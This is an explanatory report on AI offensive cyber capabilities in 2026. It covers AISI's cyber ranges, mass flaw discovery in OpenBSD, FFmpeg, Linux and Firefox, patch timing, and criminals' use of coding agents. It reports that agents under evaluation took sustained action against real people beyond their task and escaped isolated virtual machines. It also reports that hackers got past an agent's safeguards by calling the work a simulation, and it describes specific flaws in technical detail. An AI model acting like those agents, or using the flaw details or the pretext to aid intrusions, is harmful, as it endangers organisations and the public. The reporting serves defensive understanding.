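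The network part has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The model starts from one entry point and has to spread to other machines, not all of which have a flaw. Some of the networks also have defences, such as antivirus software or honeypots (decoy machines that no legitimate user has reason to touch).

Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, giving each the same prompts and step limits. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best, completing 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. In some tests, the researchers gave hints, such as which pages were vulnerable or how the network was laid out. More concrete hints raised the scores to 33.0% and 46.3%. The web score doubled, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding where to attack. Someone who already knows the target, such as a former employee, might therefore get much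 more out of the same model.

A score of 16.1% is still a concern, because an intruder may need only one vulnerability of the right type. If every vulnerability counts equally, that score is about 18 of the 110, or more than one per application on average. The low network scores are stronger evidence of weakness, since an attack that stalls after three machines may never reach anything valuable. Liu and colleagues concluded that the systems could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish, a judgement that predates Astra.

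### A network with no planted route

AISI wanted the hardened range Zero Energy to stay difficult for some time. It spent five months building the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and did not deliberately include a route to the goal. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

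The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate account systems for the office, management and research, so a password stolen from one should not open the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines run protective software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic. The model starts on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the company's network, but no account on that network. Its goal is to get the hash of the research administrator's password, a scrambled version that an intruder can often use in place of the password. AISI gave the models this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

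GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI said it might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). A true success rate as low as about 74% could produce 12 successes in 12 runs, but the difference from Sol's results is far too large to be due to chance.

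| AISI range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy: hardened company, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
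| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one interrupted |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The successful runs were also cheap. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' methods may matter more than their success rate. They had no planted flaw to find, so they had to do something like research. Help Net Security reported that they formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model that could only apply known techniques would presumably have got stuck, so the result weakens the argument that AI is dangerous only to organisations that neglect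 basic security.

However, a mistake by AISI made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, quotes AISI's acknowledgement that the models had in effect started from a position of "assumed compromise", though still without a password. The runs are therefore good evidence of what Astra can do after getting in, but weak evidence that it could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

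### From a simulated network to a real one

Zero Energy differs from a real company in ways that both help and hinder an attacker. AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The set includes Credential Guard, which shields login secrets that intruders commonly steal. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A company with those protections and patches would be harder to attack.

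On the other hand, Zero Energy had no employees to trick with a fake login page and no old, forgotten servers. It was also small and ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts and security. These services may give defenders better monitoring, but they also add accounts and settings that someone can misconfigure. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. His judgement is informed, because his agency sees how companies run their systems, but AISI did not measure the share.

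Whether a model passes also depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a failed run shows only that the model failed within its token limit. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum for the same reason, and adds that better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve them. A $100,000 ransom would pay for almost 600 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, if a gang could get the model to comply.

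Ordinary customers get the model with the safeguards that AISI had switched off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, a 91.5% refusal rate would give someone about an even chance of getting at least one answer in eight tries. But an intrusion takes far more than one answer. An agent working for 15 hours needs the model to comply repeatedly, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. However, the 91.5% figure comes from OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, and criminals will look for others.

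Safety precautions can also make tests less realistic. AISI used to give some agents internet access during cyber evaluations, because attackers have it too. In August 2026, it reported that agents had used this access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. The Zero Energy runs took place offline, so the models, unlike a real attacker's agent, could not look up documentation or download ready-made tools.

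The tests are also becoming too easy faster than AISI can replace them. A model completed Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, and AISI has warned that models may be able to complete new ranges before it finishes building them. Once every new model passes a range, AISI can still use it to show that a model is dangerous, but not whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Governments and developers that rely on such comparisons to decide who gets a model early would then have less evidence.

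### Would anyone notice the attack?

In the same March article, the NCSC described attacks by the models of the time as noisy and fairly easy to detect. An agent that tries every possible way in leaves far more traces than an intruder who has worked out which one is open. The tests gave models little reason to avoid detection. The Last Ones did not penalize them for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

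The remark has since gained some support. The systems that Liu and colleagues tested triggered honeypots and left warning signs for defenders, although they also altered their attack code to get past protective software. Honeypots are a strong test of caution because they give defenders few false alarms. An agent that searches a network indiscriminately will probably touch one eventually, and a security team can then cut it off.

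Zero Energy provides only limited evidence about defended networks, because it had automated protection but no security team. Blocking software mainly detects known malicious programs and behaviour, while a person might investigate why a computer with no account in the network is suddenly connecting to the research servers. AISI's runs therefore cannot show how many of the 23 successes a competent team would have stopped.

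According to Diario TI, Haigh still expected such attacks to be detectable in December but warned that detection helps only if defenders react in time. The times from Zero Energy show why that could be hard. An intrusion that began at 10 p.m. and matched the quickest run would be over by 3:18 a.m. Even GPT-6 Astra's median of nearly 43 hours fits between Friday evening and Monday morning. A company whose security staff work office hours might record the whole attack but not read the record until the data had been stolen. Attacks on real networks may take longer, and an agent might have to slow down to avoid being noticed.

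A direct test would run the same model on the same network with and without a security team. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had neither, so the direct evidence of noisy behaviour still comes from models older than Astra.

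## Finding flaws in real software and the race to patch them

A company that cannot monitor its network overnight can still be safe from an attack if it has already patched the flaw the attack depends on. Whether it can patch in time depends on who finds the flaw first and how fast the fix reaches its machines. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used their strongest models to look for flaws in widely used software, and each reported more serious flaws than maintainers could fix quickly.

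### What Mythos Preview found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for zero-days with a simple set-up. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and gave it a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "find a vulnerability". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that hundreds of copies would not find the same flaw, and they began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw. Another copy then checked each report and discarded flaws that would affect almost nobody.

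One search turned up a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When data travels over the internet, the receiving computer acknowledges what has arrived. Since 1998, OpenBSD has accepted acknowledgements of separate ranges and kept a list of the gaps between them, so that it resends only the missing data. The code checked that each acknowledged range ended at a plausible position but did not check where the range started. An attacker could give a start about two billion positions away, which overflowed the calculation OpenBSD used to compare positions. OpenBSD then treated the start as lying both before the gap and after everything acknowledged so far. It deleted the only gap in its list, tried to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashed.

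An attacker could use this flaw to repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. It would be little use to a thief, who needs the machine running, but it could help someone who wants to disrupt a service. Anthropic ran the search on OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000 in total and found several dozen other flaws. The run that found this one cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a better measure of what it cost to find the flaw.

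The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets that number too. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty position for part of the picture and writes data where it should not. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, and fuzzers, which feed a program millions of random files to try to crash it, had never hit this case. A model that reads the code can notice that the number has two conflicting meanings without having to trigger the flaw by chance.

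A flaw's age is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit and did not rate it critical. They also claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said in its announcement that these included some in every major operating system and web browser.

### Checking and fixing the findings

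Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check the reports before it sent them to maintainers. In 198 reports, the contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time, and were within one level of it 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this agreement held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. However, Anthropic sent the contractors the findings that looked most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

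The model is less likely to have imagined many of the flaws, because most were memory errors, where a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory, and a standard tool can confirm these automatically. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by the older Opus 4.6, Mozilla confirmed every one. There is no such simple check for a flaw like a payroll website showing the wrong person's payslip, because the site doesn't crash. Models also find fewer flaws in websites when they cannot read the source code. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities in one such test.

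Outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic kept the rest secret. For some of these, it published hashes, which work like fingerprints of the withheld documents, and promised to publish the documents themselves within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Anyone will then be able to use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had a particular document in April, but not that its contents were correct.

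By June, the backlog had grown. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gave Anthropic's total as 23,019 findings in more than a thousand open-source projects, 6,202 of which Anthropic estimated to be high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the findings (about 7%) to maintainers, who had patched 97 (about 6% of those reported). Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each report to avoid flooding small projects with unverified ones.

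### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

The Linux kernel runs Android phones, cloud services, supercomputers and many other machines. OpenAI searched it in mid-October 2026 with the model that it released the next month as GPT-6 Cyber. Different groups of agents handled each stage, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) described:

| Stage | What the agents produced |
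|---|---|
| Choosing what to read | About 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code |
| Searching that code | 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours |
| Triggering each flaw in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced flaws in 30 hours |
| Writing exploits | 1,169 exploits that gave full control, and 291 that leaked information |
| Grouping exploits of the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws with a full-control exploit |

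Press accounts disagreed about what the last number, 948, counted. Zon.it's *GPT-6 Cyber trova 948 potenziali falle in Linux* (2026) noted that some described 948 potential problems and others 948 working exploits. OpenAI's own statements confirm the second description. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* said the run had validated 948 vulnerabilities, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) quoted the company as reporting "948 working local privilege escalation (LPE) exploits". The potential flaws were the 2,308 candidates at the start of the run.

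Business Today added that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. By OpenAI's count, when it finished its analysis ten days after the scan began, kernel developers had already patched 61 of the flaws and people were publicly reporting or discussing another 299. OpenAI probably subtracted both groups from 948, which leaves exactly 588. If so, more than a third of the flaws were no longer secret, and anyone hoarding them for an attack would soon have lost the use of them.

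Local privilege escalation lets someone who can already run programs as an ordinary user gain root access, which is full control of the machine. The 948 exploits would help an intruder who has already stolen a junior employee's password and wants to control the server it gives access to. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026) made clear that they do not provide the initial way into a company. OpenAI advised treating an ordinary account on an out-of-date system as equivalent to root access when the attacker is well resourced.

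The run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges customers for its models, or about $1,280 per flaw. This excludes the cost of the people who built the system and checked its results. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* compared the cost with the $20,000 to $70,000 that hacking competitions have paid for a single exploit of this kind, and put the hypothetical value of all 948 at up to $66.3 million. But no competition would pay its usual prize 948 times, so the estimate is a poor measure of what OpenAI saved. The price of one exploit matters more to a criminal, who could stop the search as soon as it produced something useful.

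The agents sometimes misidentified the flaw they had exploited. In an early run they reported 200 exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these gained root access through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI had to correct this because a patch for the assigned flaw would have left the other one open, but the mistake would not matter to a criminal who only wanted root access.

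### What Mozilla and the kernel maintainers confirm

OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber to Detect and Patch Software Vulnerabilities* reported that the model also found 30 known problems to be more serious than people had thought.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quoted Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer at Mozilla, who confirmed that the model had found unknown high-severity flaws and helped Mozilla ship fixes to millions of users. His statement did not mention the number 81. Hardwareluxx reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the findings, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reported that it had patched all 81. Even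 the lower figure is good evidence that most of the flaws were real.

Support from the kernel's maintainers is more general. Linux creator Linus Torvalds mentioned "various AI fixes" in his update of 8 November and said that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". He was describing a kernel release, not verifying OpenAI's count. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another leading maintainer, published a graph in September showing a steep rise in recorded kernel vulnerabilities, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that maintainers felt "completely overwhelmed".

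These statements confirm that AI tools are finding many real flaws in Linux, but OpenAI is still the only source for the figure of 948. OpenAI has sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. As developers accept or reject them, outsiders will be able to see how many of the findings are valid.

### How a patch helps attackers

A patch can show a careful reader where the flaw was. If a fix to OpenBSD added the missing check on where a range starts, anyone comparing the old and new code could work out that a strange starting position used to cause trouble. They would then have a starting point for attacking every machine still running the old version. Security specialists call such a flaw an N-day: the software's maintainers know about it, but many users have not yet installed the fix.

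Turning a patch into an exploit used to take skill and patience. Open-source projects publish their changes line by line, but often without saying which ones fix a security problem, so an attacker had to read many changes to find a useful one. For closed-source software such as Windows, the attacker had to compare the machine code of the versions before and after the patch. A model can do much of this reading. An agent can also rebuild the old version in a virtual machine and try different inputs until one triggers the flaw. The Atlantic Council reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Some criminals already automate this kind of analysis.

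The time saved matters because users install patches gradually. If administrators update half of the remaining unpatched systems every 30 days, the share still open to attack after *t* days is 0.5^(*t*/30). An attacker with an exploit ready on day 1 can target about 98% of the systems, nearly twice the 50% still open on day 30.

| Day the exploit is ready | Unpatched systems, if all get the update eventually | Unpatched systems, if 10% never get it |
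|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 7 | 85% | 87% |
| 30 | 50% | 55% |
| 90 | 12.5% | 21% |
| 365 | 0.02% | 10% |

Administrators would have to patch half of the systems within a day to leave a day-1 attacker with only the other half. Browsers and phones can manage this because they mostly update themselves. A hospital that tests each update before installing it on medical systems cannot patch that quickly, and an update that breaks one of those systems could harm patients.

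Open-source software gives attackers an additional head start. Linux kernel developers accept fixes in public before the companies that package Linux can test and release them, so attackers can study a fix that most users cannot yet install. Shared components cause the same delay. OpenAI's models produced exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a compression library built into other programs, and users of those programs may have to wait for each one to include the repaired version.

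### Who gains more

Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Mozilla can run a model on a new version of Firefox and fix what it finds before release, and a single fix then protects every user who updates. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it only until somebody else reports it. Carlini and colleagues noted that people once feared fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now use them all the time to find flaws. They expect language models to follow the same path in the long run, though they warned that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

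Mozilla's experience supports the hopeful view. Its engineers had found that earlier AI tools raised too many false alarms to use widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that this changed once an agent could write and run its own tests, because it could then discard suspected flaws it couldn't reproduce. The engineers then built their own system on top of their existing fuzzing tools to search Firefox for flaws.

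GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox even after Mozilla had hardened it with several generations of frontier models. Searching the code with one model may protect it from attackers who have that model or a weaker one, but not from attackers who get the next model before defenders do. Defenders would have to repeat the search with each new model, and get access early enough to finish repairs before attackers could use a similar model.

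Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a program to help open-source maintainers, acknowledged that discovery alone does not protect users and that many maintainers were sorting through more reports with the same limited time. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on, said that security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council. Models can also write patches, but OpenAI still has researchers review each one before it goes to the kernel's maintainers. Someone then has to install the patch on every affected machine.

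An attacker needs only one unpatched machine. If a company with 200 servers patched at the rate in the table, one server in 64 would still be unpatched after six months. If each server's chances were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 200 was unpatched. Companies usually patch servers in batches, so the true figure would differ, but batch updates tend to leave out forgotten machines.

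Some equipment will never get the fix. Its maker may have gone out of business or stopped supporting it, or the operator may be unable to shut it down for an update. Industrial plants often keep computers for decades. Dragos, an industrial security company, ran an OpenAI model against a mock power plant, and the model found two zero-days in the engineering software for protective relays, the devices that cut the current when something goes wrong on a power line. Finding such flaws helps defenders only if the plants can fix them or keep intruders away from the equipment.

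A ransomware gang gains most by attacking early, when almost every system in the table is still vulnerable. The 10% of systems that never get the update matter more to a terrorist group with one particular target. If a waterworks runs one of those systems, the group can still exploit the flaw a year later, after other attackers have lost interest in it.

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google's threat intelligence team. The Indian Express reported that the number Google classed as high-risk rose from 131 to more than 350. ITPro reported that Google also saw a similar rise in exploited vulnerabilities, which suggests that even if defenders were clearing out old flaws, the extra discoveries had not yet made attacks less common. The figures do not show how much of the increase in disclosures or exploitation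 came from AI.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the software. Defenders should have the advantage fairly soon with a browser that updates itself and whose maker has money and skilled staff. Owners of old or neglected equipment may be worse off for years, because models make its flaws easier to find and nobody is fixing them.

### Whether cheaper models find the same flaws

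Sceptics have a good argument that the newest models matter less than their developers claim, because older and cheaper models were already finding serious flaws in the same software. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how the security researcher Sean Heelan found a Linux kernel zero-day with OpenAI's o3 model and no special tools, though he was already checking that part of the kernel for flaws and so knew where to point the model. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code to find a remotely exploitable kernel flaw dating from 2003. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Anthropic said that the 14 rated high severity equalled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in 2025.

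If ordinary customers could already find flaws like these, restricting Mythos Preview would make less difference. In the best comparison, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the severity of the worst crash each produced. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, against 595 for Mythos Preview. The older models therefore caused a little under half as many crashes at those levels, but the totals don't show how many of the crashes came from the same flaws.

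The gap was far wider for serious results. Each of the older models caused one crash at the third of the five levels and none above it, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic also asked its models to write exploits for the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway to control another 29 times.

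This supports the reply that exploitation is the harder step. A flaw may let an attacker change only a few bytes of memory, and modern systems keep programs separate from each other and hide where things are stored. The attacker has to turn that small error into control of the machine, often by combining several flaws. Mythos Preview chained four together in one browser attack. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a finished one in the morning, although professional software engineers are not typical beginners.

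Even Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for a flaw it found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. By November, OpenAI was reporting that its agents had escaped from isolated virtual environments by combining vulnerabilities. The two companies tested different software, so this is only a rough sign of progress. OpenAI's comparison on Linux is more direct because both models used the same system. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948. Even the weaker model's 166 ways to take over a Linux machine would be more than enough for most criminals.

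The sceptics' case is stronger for flaws that already have a patch. Attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw, which removes much of the work of finding it and some of the work of exploiting it. OpenAI expects that, within a few years, less capable models may be able to write exploits once a flaw is disclosed. Attackers might then need a frontier model only for zero-days, and limiting access to the strongest models would do little to protect a company that takes months to install updates.

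## Recorded use by criminals

Criminals have not needed the strongest models to carry out cyberattacks with AI. In most publicly recorded cases, they used coding agents that anyone can subscribe to or models that anyone can download, and they exploited kinds of weakness that defenders already knew about. The cases differ mainly in how much the AI did, from writing one script to attacking a website for a day without human direction.

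### What banned users were doing

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched what each user had done to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Most of the users, 560 (67.3%), used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Davison (2026) reprinted the company's summary in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*.

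Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second half. The use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%.

The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a long list of techniques no longer identifies an expert. The best sign of a dangerous user was a system built around the model that let it move from one stage of an attack to the next with little human input.

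Anthropic chose these 832 accounts because it had enough detail to assess them, so they are not a random sample of the users it banned. It also devised the risk scores itself. Some of the rise may reflect better detection of serious misuse. The study could not cover people who used other companies' models or people Anthropic never caught.

### Help with a single task

*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had planned together to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity after the password) in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The attackers would still have needed each victim's username and password.

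The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written an exception that undermined the rule, much as a website might skip the second check for any "trusted" device but let users decide which devices to trust. As with the FFmpeg flaw, a model that reads the code can detect a contradiction that a fuzzer would probably miss.

Google inferred the use of AI from the script, without any record of the criminals' conversations with a model. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, a textbook layout and a severity score that a model had apparently invented. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google nevertheless expressed "high confidence" that AI had supported both steps, and said it did not believe the criminals had used its own Gemini model.

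Google alerted the tool's maker, which patched the flaw. Google said its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that errors in the criminals' implementation had probably also interfered with it.

Some malware queries a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor covered in the same Google report, sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model returns the places to tap or swipe, and the malware carries out the gestures. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in its app store. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, which suggests that criminals can automate some tasks without anything close to a frontier model.

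### Agents that take orders

Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking extortion group, used the coding assistant Cursor to help break into a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms in 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2026). Reuters drew on data it had reviewed and on reports by two security companies, Gambit Security and CloudSek. In logs of the exchanges, a hacker gave terse commands and Cursor responded with technical advice. The hackers had told it that the work was a simulation.

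The agent helped the hackers scan networks and look for accounts with more privileges, though many commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions. Gambit's Eyal Sela estimated that the agent made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. If that applied to the whole job, a gang that carried out ten intrusions a month could carry out 13 to 15. However, Aur0ra listed one victim, the Louisiana insurer Bayou Title, on its leak site, which typically means that the hackers failed to get a ransom.

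In an earlier case, the AI did a larger share of the work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The Japan Times listed government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions among the victims. Fox News' *Hacker exploits AI chatbot in cybercrime spree* described how the agent scanned thousands of systems, extracted login details, wrote malware and sorted the stolen files to find the most damaging ones. The agent also calculated ransoms from the victims' finances and wrote the threats.

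The hacker demanded sums ranging from $75,000 to over $500,000, but these figures do not show what anyone paid. Anthropic banned the accounts. Its description of what the AI did is well supported because it could read the hacker's requests and the model's answers, but outsiders cannot check those records. The case is some of the best evidence that a criminal has used AI for the extortion itself, on which uplift studies provide little evidence.

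Another hacker used DeepSeek and Claude to attack more than 600 corporate firewalls in 55 countries over 39 days. Amazon's security team reported the campaign in February 2026, and Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, called the method an "AI Assembly Line". Frank on Fraud's retelling, *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies*, portrayed the hacker as someone who could not compile code (turn it into a program that runs).

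### Agents that choose the next step

In the cases above, people mostly told the AI what to do next. Other attackers gave their agents a goal and let them choose the steps, with mixed results.

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, traced one campaign to a Chinese-speaking hacker who controlled an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent, running on DeepSeek, looked for vulnerable targets, downloaded public exploit code and began attacks without human intervention. But the confirmed results came from the manual part of the campaign. Someone who saw only the agent's activity could easily have credited the AI with the successful attacks.

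The Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 is a useful comparison because the company estimated how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations, while human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. It also reports that the AI sometimes made thousands of requests, often several per second. These percentages measure the amount of work rather than its importance, since a person who picks the target and decides whether to go ahead makes the most important choices while doing little of the work.

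The AI agents used in the espionage campaign also claimed to have passwords that did not exist and presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its attribution of the campaign to the Chinese state is harder to assess than its account of the AI's work. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution, and quoted a Chinese embassy spokesperson who called it "unfounded speculation."

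By the middle of 2026, much less organised attackers were building similar systems. The security company CrowdStrike found four campaigns from May to August whose operators had left their files in publicly accessible folders. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* described them:

- A Spanish- and English-speaking attacker targeted at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, stealing login details and at least one organisation's medical records. One Claude Code agent, the "Supervisor", chose the next step from a prepared plan, and another, the "Executor", carried it out.
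- An attacker who probably spoke Chinese targeted government bodies in two countries and private companies in Brazil and the United States, reaching Claude through a Chinese proxy service.
- An Indonesian attacker with limited training compromised several Indonesian government domains and some private companies.
- A Russian-speaking group stole data on corporate customers from an American vendor of sales software. A single command started a seven-stage process in which Claude Code had wide freedom to decide how to break in.

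The Indonesian case bears most directly on whether AI helps beginners. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは* (2026), the attacker gave Claude Code 819 "skills", packages of instructions from public repositories for carrying out particular tasks. He still sometimes had to push the model to keep trying. RAND's retest had shown that an agent could solve hacking challenges with simple instructions, and this attacker managed something similar against real organisations. However, CrowdStrike had to judge his ability from the files he left behind and could not know what he could have done without AI. It had only moderate confidence in its broader conclusion that agents may be turning basic intrusions into a commodity.

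### How Google's view of autonomy changed

In September 2026, Google reported that a suspected profit-seeking attacker had used AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with one prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The agents then fixed their own problems and changed internet addresses without an operator, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents sent their traffic from the victim's addresses, which made it look legitimate.

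Accounts differ on how the attack began. SiliconANGLE wrote that the attacker broke into the victim's cloud systems first and then built the agent system. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* attributed the initial break-in to the agents as well. If SiliconANGLE is right about the order, the six hours do not measure how long an agent would need to break into a company from outside.

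Even after this case, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets. A person had still written the prompt and the agents' instructions, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*.

Google said in November that it had found attackers using AI to compare web applications before and after a patch, identify the flaw, write an exploit and launch it without human intervention. Google's Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that this was the first case the company had identified of attackers automating everything from finding the vulnerability to gaining unauthorised access.

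Much of the evidence came from exploit_agent, a framework that can use several language models, both local ones and ones supplied by outside companies. Google found a copy on a server whose data suggested that its operator was targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. The code contained Russian-language comments, but these are weak evidence of who ran it, because criminals often use code that someone else wrote.

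In November, Google still did not say that AI can run a criminal business by itself. Somebody had to set up exploit_agent, and the automation that Vanderlee described ends once the attacker gets access. Other scripts could then explore the victim's system and install more malware, but turning that access into money is a separate job. By November, unlike in September, Google had seen a system go from a patch to a break-in without anyone approving the steps in between.

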